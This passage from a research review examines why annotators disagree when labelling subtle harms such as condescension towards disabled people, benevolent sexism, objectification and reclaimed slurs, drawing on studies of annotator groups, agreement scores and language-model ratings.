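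Polarisation is harder to measure in real datasets, because most texts have only a few annotators. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos therefore average a group's polarisation over all the texts in a dataset and compare it with that of random groups of the same size. If women are as divided as the random groups, gender doesn't help to explain the polarisation.

Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos applied this to Kumar and colleagues' data, the second study by Sap and colleagues, and the two DICES datasets (Aroyo and colleagues, 2023). They used only the answers about racism from DICES, where annotators judged the safety of chatbot conversations. The table shows where they found a significant effect.

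| Dataset | Ratings per text | Gender | Race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues | about 5 | no | yes |
| Sap and colleagues | about 6 | yes | no |
| DICES-350 | 123 | no | yes |
| DICES-990 | about 73 | yes | yes |

The effects of gender and race on ratings varied across datasets. Gender mattered in two of the four datasets and race in three. The result for African American annotators changed sign between the two DICES datasets. The largest effect was for transgender annotators in Kumar and colleagues' data, but it rests on only 31 data points.

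The meaning of the signs is also unclear. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos write that a positive value marks a group that disagrees with everyone else, and a negative value a group divided within itself. Their formula implies the reverse, since it subtracts the polarisation of random groups from the real group's. The women in the simulated example, who nearly all agree with each other, would get a negative value. The results can therefore suggest that a group differs from a random one, but not how.

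These results and Maurer and colleagues' can both be right, because opposite differences on individual items can cancel out in the average. Suppose women rate five jokes about wives two points higher than men do, and five jokes about husbands two points lower. Women's and men's averages over the ten jokes are identical, so gender has no effect on its own, but ratings of every joke differ by gender and polarisation could be high for each one. Goyal and colleagues found something similar in real comments, where the pools' averages were close but their ratings of individual comments differed in both directions.

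So an annotator's group can have little effect on average ratings and still explain many disagreements. A multilevel model can also detect this, but only if it includes the feature of the text that divides people, such as whether a joke is about wives or husbands.

The polarisation results are less secure than the multilevel ones. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos draw new random groups for every text, while the real groups may contain many of the same people from one text to the next. If so, a few unusual annotators can make a whole group stand out. Maurer and colleagues' annotator term deals with this problem.

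Their significance test, a one-sample t-test, also compares a group with the average of 100 random results rather than with the range in which most of them lie. That average is much less uncertain than any single result, so a fairly ordinary random group could look significant.

### How many annotators a text needs

Annotators' backgrounds can't explain every split in ratings. For some texts in the Kumar and Sap data, Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos tried every group of three or more annotators and found that every group was still polarised. They suspect that with five or six annotators, the people who would have formed a like-minded group were missing.

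They therefore looked at how the reliability of the polarisation estimates changes with the number of annotators. Adding annotators made the estimates steadier, but only slightly beyond about 20 per text. They concluded that 20 are enough, far fewer than the 123 in DICES-350. Some uncertainty remained however many they added. Only the DICES datasets have enough ratings per text to test this, and few of the conversations in them divided annotators at all, so a more divisive subject might need more annotators.

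Twenty annotators may also be too few for small groups, because the measure needs at least three people from a group. If one annotator in ten is disabled and researchers assign annotators to texts at random, only about a third of 20-person panels will include three or more disabled people. For the other texts, researchers could measure how divided the panel was but not whether disabled annotators agreed with one another.

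## Whether annotators divide more over subtle cases

Most people recognise a slur as an insult, but they may take longer to see what is wrong with a demeaning compliment unless they have heard it many times. Annotators from different groups might therefore agree about overt abuse but divide over condescension, paternalism and objectification.

There are two reasons to doubt that annotators from different groups divide more over subtle cases. Annotators may disagree about subtle texts for reasons unrelated to their group, such as missing context. They may also all overlook a slight and so agree that the text is harmless.

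People wrote the texts in all but one of the studies below.

### Condescension towards disabled people

The most direct evidence on condescension comes from *Cold, Calculated, and Condescending* (Phutane, Seelam and Vashistha, 2025), which measured toxicity and ableism (prejudice or discrimination against disabled people) in 200 comments, mostly from Twitter and Reddit. Of these, 175 were ableist. The other 25 either had nothing to do with disability or described someone's own experience of it, such as being unable to wear a mask because of a heart condition.

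The researchers recruited 130 disabled and 60 non-disabled people through Prolific and gave them definitions of toxicity and ableism. Each person rated up to ten comments on two ten-point scales. The table shows the average ratings.

| | Disabled annotators | Non-disabled annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Ableist comments: toxicity | 7.07 | 6.01 |
| Ableist comments: ableism | 7.15 | 6.19 |
| Other comments: toxicity | 2.55 | 2.44 |
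| Other comments: ableism | 2.23 | 2.25 |

Disabled annotators rated the ableist comments about one point higher than non-disabled annotators did, a difference of half a standard deviation or slightly less. The two groups barely differed on the other comments. This suggests that the non-disabled annotators weren't simply more lenient about everything, although ratings of the harmless comments were already so low that they had little room to be lower.

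The researchers' search method probably widened the gap. They searched for posts in which disabled people had called a remark offensive or ableist, so a disabled person had already objected to many of the remarks. Slights that disabled people usually let pass would be less likely to enter the dataset.

The non-disabled averages are also based on few ratings, since sixty people rating ten comments each could supply only three per comment on average. A few unusually lenient people could therefore have lowered many comments' scores. Maurer and colleagues' annotator term addresses this problem.

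"Disabled" is a broad category too. About a third of the disabled participants were blind or had low vision, and more than half reported a psychological condition. If the researchers distributed comments at random, most of the disabled people who judged a remark about blindness had no visual impairment. The participants' average age was 38, so their ratings are weak evidence of how people in their eighties respond to patronising speech.

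### Implicit comments and software

Phutane and colleagues separated subtle ableist comments from overt ones. They classed 113 as implicit, because the ableism seemed unintended and took the form of patronising remarks, invasive questions or similar slights. The other 62 were explicit, with slurs, threats or arguments for eugenics. Team members reached a kappa of only 0.59 on this distinction, so deciding which comments are subtle also takes some judgement.

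But the researchers used the distinction between implicit and explicit comments only to compare disabled people with software. Disabled and non-disabled people differed on a set of comments that was about two thirds implicit, but the researchers did not report the difference separately for each type, so their results don't show whether the two groups differed more on implicit comments.

The software included four language models from 2024: GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini Flash, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1. On explicit comments, the models' toxicity ratings were close to those of disabled people. On implicit comments, three of the four models gave significantly lower ratings than disabled people did, and Gemini's ratings differed most from theirs.

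Disabled annotators rated the comment "Wow your fashion sense is amazing even though you can't see" 8.40, while Gemini rated it 2.60. Its words are all friendly, but it is condescending because it assumes that a blind person would normally dress badly. Disabled annotators gave 9.67 to a comment telling an autistic person to think of autism as a gift because it makes people smart, and GPT-4 gave it 3.80.

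Gemini, Claude and GPT-4 did not differ significantly from non-disabled annotators in their toxicity ratings, so those annotators may have underrated implicit comments too. This is only an indirect hint, because two sets of ratings can have similar averages while differing on individual comments. Newer models might also rate the comments differently.

The models also overestimated ableism in some comments. One comment, written mostly in capitals, explained that a common word for people with dwarfism is a slur that still affects them. Disabled annotators gave it 1.33 for ableism, while Claude gave it 6.6 and Llama 6.0. A moderation system with this fault could remove disabled people's own objections to ableism.

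Some disagreements were about what counts as ableism, not about what a remark implied. Llama's output often described comments as "not ableist, but potentially condescending". One disabled participant replied that condescension is itself ableism, whatever the speaker intended. The two interpretations of the comments were much the same, but a yes-or-no label for ableism would record a complete disagreement.

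Disabled participants did not always take the harsher view. Gemini called a comment praying for God to take away someone's wheelchair "extremely malicious", but a disabled participant thought people who say such things may not realise that some injuries and illnesses leave a person needing a wheelchair permanently. Another participant, however, used the word "dehumanizing" about the advice that "You shouldn't let your disability hold you back", which many people would consider encouraging.

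### Benevolent sexism

Research on paternalism has often concerned the treatment of women. In 1996 the psychologists Peter Glick and Susan Fiske described benevolent sexism as beliefs that feel positive to the person who holds them but restrict women to certain roles. An article in The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, gives the example of saying that many nurses are women because women are more nurturing and so better suited to the job. This flatters women but also implies that they are less suited to other jobs.

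Glick and Fiske thought that hostile and benevolent attitudes arise from the same features of relations between men and women. One is paternalism, which *Ambivalent attitudes toward women and men* (Rollero and Fedi, 2012) describes as including both domination and protective affection. Glick later wrote that benevolent sexism, unlike hostile sexism, predicts patronising discrimination in organisations. For example, a manager might not offer a mother a post abroad because he has decided it would be too hard on her.

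An annotator can label benevolent sexism as sexism only if they recognise it. Barreto and Ellemers (2005), in *The burden of benevolent sexism*, studied how 235 women and men responded to people who supposedly held either hostile or benevolent sexist beliefs, and varied whether these people were men or women. Other psychologists cite the study as evidence that many women and men do not recognise benevolent sexism as a form of prejudice.

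A subtle remark could produce more agreement than a blunt one if most annotators consider it fine. For example, if 20 per cent of women and 10 per cent of men would call a protective remark sexist, a woman and a man chosen at random would give the same answer 74 per cent of the time, nearly always that the remark is fine. If 60 per cent of women and 50 per cent of men would object to a blunter remark, the difference between women and men would still be ten percentage points, but the pair would agree only half the time.

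Disagreement is greatest when about half of the annotators object to a text. It falls when nearly everyone notices the slight and when hardly anyone does. A high agreement score on benevolent sexism could therefore mean that annotators understand it well or that most of them miss it.

### Attitudes and sexist labels

Annotators' beliefs about women and society may matter more than their gender. Jiang, Vitsakis and colleagues (2024), in *Re-examining Sexism and Misogyny Classification with Annotator Attitudes*, asked 43 people in the UK, 19 women and 24 men, to label texts from two existing datasets of sexism and misogyny. The researchers collected up to 23 labels for each of 1,600 texts and measured three attitudes among the annotators:

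- right-wing authoritarianism, which goes with cultural conservatism and traditional beliefs
- social dominance orientation, or approval of hierarchies in which some groups have power over others
- hostile neosexism, which includes opposition to policies that improve women's status and the belief that feminism unfairly disadvantages men

They then estimated how each attitude affected the odds of labelling a text sexist or misogynistic. Like Maurer and colleagues, they used a model with a separate term for each annotator. In the table, an odds multiplier above 1 means these annotators were more likely to apply the label than the comparison group.

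| Annotators | Compared with | Estimate (standard error) | Odds multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| High authoritarianism | moderate | 2.61 (0.96) | 13.6 |
| Very high authoritarianism | moderate | 0.73 (1.21) | 2.1 |
| High social dominance | moderate | −1.71 (0.69) | 0.18 |
| High neosexism | moderate | −1.54 (0.60) | 0.21 |
| Men | women | 1.16 (0.54) | 3.2 |

If an annotator with moderate scores would label a text sexist half the time, an otherwise similar annotator with high authoritarianism would do so 93 per cent of the time, one with high social dominance 15 per cent and one with high neosexism 18 per cent. These three effects remained significant after the researchers corrected for testing several effects at once.

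The same was not true of the effect of gender. Men were also estimated to apply the label more often than women, the opposite of what many people would expect. This result gives little support for hiring only women in order to catch more sexism.

With so few annotators, the size of these effects is very uncertain. The 95 per cent range for high authoritarianism runs from about 2 to nearly 90 times the odds. People with very high authoritarianism did not differ significantly from those with moderate scores, which is hard to explain if authoritarianism itself makes people apply the label more readily. Jiang and colleagues suggest that uneven group sizes may be responsible.

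They also suggest that authoritarian annotators applied the label more often because authoritarianism is associated with benevolent sexism. Someone who thinks men should protect women may be quick to condemn crude remarks about them, but might see nothing wrong with the manager who kept a mother from working abroad. The model can't test this because it has no term for whether a text was hostile or benevolent.

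Jiang and colleagues cite a finding that would fit the idea. Hettiachchi and colleagues (2023) had crowd workers label misogynistic language and found that those with lower benevolent sexism scores agreed more with experts. But this could also mean that the experts shared those workers' attitudes.

A bigger problem for Jiang and colleagues is that their annotators agreed hardly more than they would have by chance (alpha = 0.02). They differed in how often they called texts sexist, and agreed very little on which texts were sexist. Some may have answered carelessly, even though the researchers hired only workers with a record of approved work. The results are therefore better evidence that attitudes affect how readily people apply a label than that attitudes affect how people read a particular sentence.

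### Compliments that objectify

The clearest example of a split between women and men over objectification comes from a very small pilot. *PejorativITy* (Muti, Ruggeri and colleagues, 2024) studied Italian words that can be neutral or belittling, such as *balena* ("whale", but also used for a fat woman) and *bambola* ("doll", but also used for an attractive woman).

The researchers recruited six annotators with backgrounds such as linguistics and gender studies and split them into two groups of two women and one man. Each group labelled 50 tweets without guidelines, marking whether the word was pejorative and whether the tweet was misogynistic. Alpha was 0.50 for misogyny in both groups. For pejorative words, it was 0.48 in one group and 0.33 in the other.

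Muti and colleagues noticed that the men tended not to count sexually objectifying compliments, such as "Wow sei una bambola!" ("Wow, you're a doll!"), as pejorative. We would expect this division if objectification is easier for its targets to see. But there were only two men, and the researchers give no figures for how often they differed from the women, so the pattern could reflect those two men's own views.

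The researchers settled the matter by counting objectifying compliments as pejorative. They also wrote rules for other common disagreements. For example, tweets with too little context count as neutral. All six annotators then used the rules to label the 50 most debated tweets and reached an alpha of 0.53. The rules probably helped, since these were the hardest tweets, although the annotators had already seen some of them.

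A single annotator labelled all 1,200 tweets in the final dataset. Muti and colleagues chose her because she was an expert in gender studies, linguistics and language technology and had been a target of misogyny. The labelling thus combined a written standard with the judgement of someone from the group described. Perspectivists would object that the dataset no longer shows that anyone read the compliments differently.

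Muti and colleagues note that the compliment "che bella bambola ciao tesoro" ("what a beautiful doll, hi darling") might not count as misogynistic, because it expresses no hatred of women. They class it as benevolent sexism instead. A classifier trained only on the misogyny labels could therefore fail to flag objectifying compliments.

Another small dataset offers weak evidence of a gender difference. In *Let-Mi* (Mulki and Ghanem, 2021), two women and a man labelled 6,603 Arabic replies to female journalists who had covered the 2019 protests in Lebanon. The labels included threats, sexual harassment, and stereotyping and objectification. Kappa was 0.86 between the two women, but 0.82 and 0.81 between each woman and the man.

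Mulki and Ghanem attribute some of the disagreements to gender. One reply said that a journalist should attend to her Botox and leave politics alone, then cursed her. The two female annotators labelled it stereotyping, while the male annotator labelled it a curse. All three considered it misogynistic, so a yes-or-no label for misogyny would have hidden the difference. But even if gender had no effect, the man would have a one in three chance of agreeing least with the others.

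### A subtle category with high agreement

Annotators don't always disagree much about objectification. *Detecting Objectifying Language in Online Professor Reviews* (Waller and Gorman, 2020) studies reviews from RateMyProfessors.com, where students could once rate professors as "hot". One student wrote that they "Def didn't mind looking at" a chemistry professor throughout the class. Two annotators labelled some of the reviews using written guidelines, and their agreement on whether a review was objectifying had a kappa of 0.80.

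The guidelines made the task easier by having annotators judge a comment's subject instead of its harm. A review counted as objectifying if it described a professor's appearance, demeanour, clothes or resemblance to someone else. Under the rules for awkward cases, wanting to marry a professor counted, but "Damn, I love that man" did not. Calling an accent "cute" also counted, but finding it hard to understand did not.

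Two people can apply these rules without agreeing about what is wrong with objectification. The rules also cover remarks that some readers would consider harmless, such as a passing mention of a professor's "nice smile". Waller and Gorman deliberately included more reviews of "hot" professors, so objectifying comments were more common than in ordinary reviews, which would tend to raise kappa.

Disagreement can be a poor sign of subtlety, because guidelines can settle how to label a subtle remark. They do so for the chemistry student's remark, which contains no insult and only treats the professor as something to look at. Condescension may be harder to define by subject, because a patronising remark can be about anything. Pérez-Almendros and colleagues' annotators reached a kappa of only 0.41 despite detailed guidelines.

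### Overt and implicit hate compared

The best way to test whether subtlety increases disagreement is to have the same people label subtle and overt texts under the same instructions. Bokaei, Magdy and Webber (2026) did this for hate speech in *ParsHate*. Three native Persian speakers labelled 10,000 tweets published between 2013 and 2022, deciding whether each was hateful and, if so, whether the hate was explicit or implicit. They also marked the words that justified the label.

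Annotators needed a discussion to settle the labels for about 16 per cent of implicitly hateful tweets, compared with 6 per cent of explicitly hateful ones. They also agreed less on which words expressed the hate when it was implicit, with a kappa of 0.44 against 0.64. Some of that difference may arise because implicit hate tended to take up longer passages, which give annotators more chances to disagree about where the passage begins and ends.

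Three yes-or-no votes on whether a tweet is hateful always produce a majority, so many of the discussions were probably about other questions, such as which group the tweet targeted. The figures show that implicit tweets were harder to label in full, but not necessarily that annotators were more likely to disagree about whether they contained any hate.

The disagreements also had causes other than the annotators' social groups. Kappa was lowest, at 0.43, for hate conveyed through a cultural or historical reference, which Bokaei and colleagues attribute mainly to some annotators recognising political or historical allusions that others missed. For sarcasm and figurative language, where kappa was 0.55, annotators often disagreed over whether a tweet was hateful or merely critical.

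Knowledge may also affect whether annotators recognise condescension. When a waiter asks a wheelchair user's companion, "And what would he like?", wheelchair users may recognise the pattern from experience, but a nurse or a sibling may know it too. If annotators disagree because some do not know the pattern, researchers could reduce disagreement by explaining it. Explaining it would not help if annotators understand the pattern equally well but differ about whether it is demeaning.

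Bokaei and colleagues counted figurative language as implicit, so "implicit" here doesn't mean subtle dehumanisation. One tweet they classed this way called Donald Trump and his supporters "beasts", which would be an overt animal comparison under most definitions of dehumanisation.

*A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026) offers a more general explanation of why unstated meaning divides people. An enthymeme is an argument that leaves out a step. In "She's eighty-four, so we asked her son", the reader has to supply the idea that people of eighty-four can't answer for themselves. In political tweets about Covid-19 and immigration, the researchers found more genuine disagreement when annotators had to work out the missing meaning themselves. When the context existed but took effort to find, annotators more often labelled inconsistently, which researchers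 could reduce by showing them more of the conversation.

People also disagree a great deal about texts that nobody considers harmless. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) reports disagreement on 48.7 per cent of the 15,383 training posts in HateXplain, a dataset in which annotators classed posts as hate speech, offensive or neither. The researchers also examined 950 test posts that had divided annotators. On 405 of them, every annotator chose either "hate speech" or "offensive", so they disagreed only about how serious the post was. Making abuse more obvious would not necessarily end this kind of disagreement, which depends on where the instructions draw the line between the two labels.

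### Why agreement scores from different datasets mislead

Comparing agreement scores for overt and subtle language across different datasets can mislead. Overt dehumanisation can produce high scores. In *Unifying Models of Intergroup Hostility in Online Discourse* (Gerard, Mendelsohn and Lerman, 2026), two trained annotators judged posts from the 2024 US presidential election for six kinds of hostile rhetoric, and their kappa for dehumanisation was 0.82. The paper's definition of dehumanisation includes denying people's agency and individuality, but its examples are mostly blunt, such as the claim that immigrants in Springfield were eating people's pets.

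Annotators can also agree fairly well on subtle harms. For *ABLEIST*, Phutane, Jung and colleagues (2025) asked six language models to write conversations between hiring managers about job candidates, many of them disabled. The conversations were rarely hostile. In one, a manager says that with the right tools disabled people "can be just as productive as anyone else". Three of the researchers labelled 60 conversations for eight harms, including infantilisation, tokenism, and the assumption that a disabled candidate needs rescuing. They reached an alpha of 0.71.

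| Study | What annotators judged | Annotators | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gerard and colleagues | Dehumanisation in election posts | 2 | kappa 0.82 |
| Waller and Gorman | Objectification of professors | 2 | kappa 0.80 |
| Phutane and colleagues | Subtle ableism in AI-written conversations | 3 | alpha 0.71 |
| Bokaei and colleagues | Implicit hate in Persian tweets | 3 | kappa 0.51 |
| Engelmann and colleagues | Dehumanisation in forums and subtitles | 2 | alpha 0.49 |
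| Jiang and colleagues | Sexism and misogyny | 43 | alpha 0.02 |

Agreement scores don't fall steadily as the language becomes subtler. Annotators agreed more about patronising conversations in job selection than about dehumanisation in forums and subtitles, much of which consisted of animal comparisons. Differences in the studies' methods could explain most of this pattern.

The scores for dehumanisation from Gerard and colleagues and from Engelmann and colleagues show how much such differences can matter. Gerard and colleagues used GPT-5 to select posts for annotation that were likely to be clear positives or negatives, which may have left out many borderline posts. Engelmann and colleagues let annotators answer "not sure", and found that agreement rose from about 0.49 to 0.55 when they excluded passages with that answer.

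In a small sample, a few more disagreements can lower a high kappa considerably. Gerard and colleagues' annotators initially judged 100 posts for dehumanisation and disagreed on four. If they had disagreed on seven, while using each label about as often, kappa would have dropped from 0.82 to roughly 0.69. They did disagree on seven of the 100 posts they judged for calls to harmful action, where kappa was 0.50 because they labelled fewer posts positive.

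The annotators in Phutane, Jung and colleagues' study had helped develop the definitions, and they reached an alpha of 0.71 only after several rounds of labelling and discussion. Four experts with lived experience of disability had also helped refine the definitions. The score shows that people who work closely together can learn to apply the same idea of infantilisation, but not that strangers would agree or that disabled and non-disabled annotators would apply it in the same way.

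*Divided by discipline?* (2024), a review of research on detecting online sexism and misogyny, notes that having many categories can affect agreement because annotators with different experience and values sort texts differently. Two people may agree that a remark about Botox is misogynistic but disagree about whether it is a stereotype or a curse. Their disagreement would appear in a dataset with eight labels that separate these types, but not in one that only labels remarks as misogynistic or not.

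A single score can also hide how little subtle language a dataset contains. Going by the reported percentages, 23 of the 55 passages that both of Engelmann and colleagues' annotators called dehumanising contained animal metaphors, and 16 were negative judgements of a group. Only six denied people's agency and five objectified them. Even those five may not all have been subtle, since the instructions gave calling a man "nothing more than dirt" as an example of objectification. The alpha of 0.49 is therefore mostly evidence about overt dehumanisation.

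### Low agreement and group differences

Lower agreement on subtle texts, even in a fair comparison, would not show that social groups read them differently. If half the women and half the men call a remark sexist, agreement is poor but women and men do not differ. Jiang and colleagues' annotators agreed at almost chance level, yet gender had no significant effect on their labels.

High agreement doesn't rule out a group difference either, since annotators from the same background may overlook the same things. Most studies in the table above had only two or three annotators, too few to separate the effect of a group from the habits of one person.

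A direct test would need many disabled and non-disabled annotators to each rate both overt and subtle texts. Researchers could then check whether the two groups differ more on the subtle texts. Suppose disabled annotators gave slurs an average of 9.2 out of 10 and patronising compliments 6.5, while non-disabled annotators gave them 8.9 and 4.5. The groups would differ by 0.3 points on slurs and by 2 points on compliments.

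Phutane, Seelam and Vashistha have nearly everything needed for this test. They have ratings from disabled and non-disabled people and have divided the ableist comments into implicit and explicit ones. But they would need more non-disabled annotators and would have to account for the scale's upper limit. If both groups rate slurs close to 10, their ratings can't differ much, so the gap on compliments would look larger even if the groups disagreed just as strongly about how bad slurs are.

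The choice of texts could also predetermine the result. *Activating the Annotator* (2026) describes a set of short posts that contain no slurs, calls for harm or direct dehumanisation. A reader unfamiliar with the topic would probably not flag them. The researchers included a post only if someone with experience of the targeted group would plausibly read it differently, not just react more strongly. They excluded posts that were merely vague.

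For each post, annotators rate the harm on a five-point scale, explain their answer in at least 50 words, and say how relevant their own identity or experience felt. Those explanations could help separate an annotator who missed an implication from one who saw it and didn't mind. But the researchers chose posts on which they expected experience to matter, and they say any effects they find should be read as an upper limit. Such a collection can show how much annotators' readings differ on the hardest cases, but not how often they disagree about an ordinary patronising remark.

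## Whether members of a targeted group agree with each other

In Phutane, Seelam and Vashistha's study of online ableism, disabled people rated ableist comments about one point higher on average than non-disabled people did. That average can hide a lot of disagreement among disabled people. If they disagree, the label a researcher records depends on which of them answered. Suvarna and colleagues' in-group labels, for example, came from only three people per post.

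The studies below measured attitudes to slurs, ableism, sexism and microaggressions. People wrote all the texts except one set of short stories, which a language model generated.

### Reclaimed slurs

Members of a group sometimes reclaim a slur, using it among themselves with pride or affection. In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) studied how Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women read posts that may use slurs this way. They recruited 21 annotators through the AI research networks Black in AI, Queer in AI and Women in ML. Each annotator chose a slur that their own community had reclaimed (the n-word, the f-word for gay men or the b-word for women) and judged 100 posts that contained it. The paper gives two different counts of annotators per slur, but its figures for missing answers are consistent with nine annotators for the b-word and six for each of the others.

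Annotators said whether the word was reclaimed and whether it was derogatory. They also said whether they would want a moderation system to report the post as hate speech, first assuming the author belonged to the group, then assuming the author did not. The table gives Krippendorff's alpha for each question.

| Question | F-word | B-word | N-word |
|---|---|---|---|
| What kind of reclamation, if any? | 0.07 | 0.18 | 0.05 |
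| Is the word derogatory here? | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| Report it, if the author is in the group? | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| Report it, if the author is an outsider? | 0.24 | 0.25 | −0.06 |

Annotators called the word derogatory in about 58 per cent of cases, so rarity can't explain the low agreement scores for derogatory use. At that rate, an alpha of 0.33 means that two annotators would agree on about two-thirds of posts, compared with about half by chance.

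The negative alpha for the n-word may exaggerate the disagreement, because alpha, like kappa, tends to be low when one answer is rare. Most of the Black annotators may have wanted almost any outsider's use of the word reported.

Some of the disagreement came from missing context. One post joked about people who "want a lemonade moment so bad", which one reader took as a reference to Beyoncé and another considered nonsense. Chance and colleagues also gave annotators no training, because they assumed people in these networks already understood the task.

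Interviews with seven of the annotators suggested deeper differences. A trans interviewee thought the f-word belonged more to gay men who aren't trans, so they did not reclaim it. Another interviewee said slurs in their native language reflected class and caste, and that the English word seemed more "chic". Interviewees who had judged the b-word said older people mostly used it as an insult, while younger people were more likely to reclaim it.

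Chance and colleagues don't claim that their annotators represent anyone else. They also had no out-group annotators, so their results can't show whether insiders agree with each other more or less than outsiders would. Slurs are very different from subtle dehumanisation, although two members of a targeted group might disagree in much the same way about whether "sweetie" is affectionate or belittling.

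### Disabled people in India and the United States

In *Disability Across Cultures*, Phutane and Vashistha (2025) asked 130 disabled people in the United States and 45 in India to rate the toxicity and ableism of online comments from 0 to 10. The 100 comments came from the earlier ableism dataset, and 85 of them were ableist.

On average, the Indian participants rated the ableist comments higher for ableism than the Americans did (6.97 versus 6.47), and they also rated the harmless comments higher. But the two groups differed greatly on individual comments, as these ableism ratings show.

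| Comment | India | United States |
|---|---|---|
| "All people with disabilities are defective" | 9.56 | 9.11 |
| "Are you sure your partner loves you?" | 8.13 | 0.67 |
| "I attended a charity for your disability once, it was very motivating" | 2.80 | 5.78 |
| Telling someone with ADHD not to be sad because they are a superhero | 2.40 | 6.89 |
| "It's amazing how positive you are!" | 1.63 | 5.28 |

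American and Indian participants both condemned the open insult. They disagreed about the kind-sounding remarks, which are closest to condescension. Many American participants thought these remarks implied low expectations, while Indian participants tended to consider the speaker's intent and called them encouraging. One said that life is harder for disabled people and that it is nice to get some recognition for staying positive.

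The speaker's relationship to the listener also affected how participants judged a comment. Phutane and Vashistha translated the comments into formal and casual Hindi, which use different words for "you". Participants found "Why don't you get better glasses?" intrusive in formal Hindi, but in casual Hindi they took it as a friend's genuine question.

Indian participants sometimes saw ableism where the Americans did not. The Americans thought the question about a partner's love was rude but could apply to anyone, while Indian participants said it could make disabled people wonder whether their partners stayed out of pity. Indian participants also objected to some kind-sounding remarks, such as "Aww, I feel so bad for your children", which they found deeply patronising.

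The averages for single comments are uncertain because the researchers aimed for only three to five ratings of each. If one of four people changes a rating from 2 to 10, the average rises by two points. Phutane and Vashistha also picked these examples to illustrate differences. Across all the ableist comments, the two countries' ableism ratings had a moderate correlation of 0.55.

The researchers also tested four language models developed in the United States, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and four developed in India. The American models rated the ableist comments 8.56 for ableism on average, well above the ratings from both groups of people, so they were not just reproducing American participants' views. On the charity comment, though, the American models' average of 6.18 was close to the American participants' 5.78 and far from the Indian participants' 2.80.

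The Indian models averaged 6.10, slightly below the Indian participants' average. Two of the four came very close to that average, but their explanations were often poor. Indian participants strongly rejected one model's claim that autism is not a disability and another's similar claim about depression. Models from India therefore did not necessarily reflect the views of disabled people there.

### Subtle ableism in short stories

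Differences between countries might matter less if researchers recruited people with similar education and training in one place. Smith, Chilton and Bragg (2026), in *Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI*, came close to this. For each of seven kinds of disability, they used GPT-4o to write a story of five to eight sentences about a disabled person at work. They generated stories until at least two of three pilot readers with that disability agreed that one contained ableism.

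The researchers then recruited 110 disabled people through Prolific, and each read the story about a disability they had. Three quarters had more than one disability. All had at least a bachelor's degree and some previous training or coursework in disability or diversity, and all agreed at least somewhat with the researchers' definitions of ableism. They completed a tutorial before they started.

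Participants said how much they agreed that each sentence was ableist. Unless they disagreed, they marked the words responsible, explained the problem and rewrote the sentence. They then did the same for the whole story. This produced 276 annotations, 210 of sentences (about two per participant) and 66 of whole stories.

Participants often chose different sentences. Fleiss' kappa ranged from 0.175 for the story about reduced mobility to 0.396 for the one about intellectual or learning disabilities. For two of the seven stories, at most half of the participants considered the story ableist overall, even though Smith and colleagues had selected all seven as examples of ableism.

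One story describes a blind woman, Emily, who feels "a sense of accomplishment" as the smell of fresh coffee fills the room. A third of the participants in a follow-up study considered this ableist, for reasons such as excessive praise and low expectations of blind people, while the others presumably read it as ordinary pleasure in her coffee.

To combine the answers, Smith and colleagues kept any phrase that at least two people had flagged for a similar reason. Each story had 15 to 18 readers, so agreement among about one in eight was enough to include a phrase in the final annotation. A majority vote would have removed many of these phrases, so the final annotation depends as much on the researchers' rule as on the community's judgement.

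### Women and benevolent sexism

Members of a group may also share the belief behind a patronising remark about them. Glick, Fiske and colleagues (2000), in *Beyond Prejudice as Simple Antipathy*, gave more than 15,000 women and men in 19 countries a questionnaire about sexist attitudes. Half of its 22 statements were hostile to women and the rest were benevolent, for example that people should rescue women first in an emergency.

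Women were more likely than men to reject hostile sexism, but the gap was smaller for benevolent sexism. This pattern was strongest in the most sexist countries. National averages for both kinds of sexism also predicted how unequal women and men were in areas such as education and professional work.

Glick and colleagues suggest two reasons why women might accept benevolent sexism. People in a subordinate group often accept beliefs that justify the existing order, especially flattering ones. Benevolent sexism also includes a promise of protection, which matters more to women where many men are hostile and women depend on men for money.

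The questionnaire measured beliefs, not judgements of texts. But an all-female panel could include several women who hold these beliefs and so see nothing to flag in a protective remark.

The study is large, but its samples make the comparison between countries less secure. Only the Dutch sample could count as representative. In 11 of the 19 countries, all the participants were college students, who may differ from other women in their views on protection and marriage. The data are also more than 25 years old.

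### Remarks on university lists

In August 2017, the libertarian Cato Institute and the polling company YouGov surveyed 2,300 Americans for the *2017 Free Speech and Tolerance Survey*. The survey asked about remarks that universities had advised staff and students to avoid as microaggressions. The table shows what share of Black and Latino respondents called some of these remarks "not offensive".

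| Remark | Black respondents | Latino respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Telling a racial minority "You are so articulate" | 56% | 63% |
| Telling a recent immigrant "You speak good English" | 67% | 77% |
| "I don't notice people's race" | 71% | 80% |
| "Everyone can succeed in this society if they work hard enough" | 77% | 89% |
| "America is the land of opportunity" | 93% | 89% |

The exception was "You are a credit to your race", which 68 per cent of Black respondents found offensive. Latino respondents were evenly divided on it.

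The Cato Institute, a libertarian organisation, has reason to welcome evidence against official lists of things not to say. But it also reported that 67 per cent of Black and 59 per cent of Latino respondents supported a confidential system for reporting offensive comments at colleges. Their tolerance of these remarks therefore did not come from general indifference to offensive speech.

Opinion about "You are so articulate" was so divided that a small panel's label would depend heavily on chance. If 44 per cent of Black Americans found it offensive, about 41 per cent of panels of three would label it offensive by majority vote. Two such panels would give it different labels nearly half the time. Even the majority view in the survey is uncertain, because the margin of error was 3 percentage points for the full sample but would have been about 8 points for Black respondents if there were 300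 of them.

The survey gave no context, so respondents also had to imagine who was speaking. "You are so articulate" is ordinary praise from a debating coach, but it may be condescending from an interviewer who sounds surprised. The survey is good evidence that many people don't find the words themselves offensive, which counts against banning them outright, but it can't show whether the interviewer's remark was condescending.

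A respondent could also find a remark condescending without being offended by it. And if microaggressions are remarks that reinforce a stereotype, as Monnica Williams argues, a remark could be one even if most respondents aren't offended by it.

### Why members disagree

Annotators from the same group sometimes disagree only because they lack context, and that disagreement should disappear once they know who is speaking. If they still disagree, the cause may be internalised norms, their values, their class, age or culture, or how the researchers recruited them.

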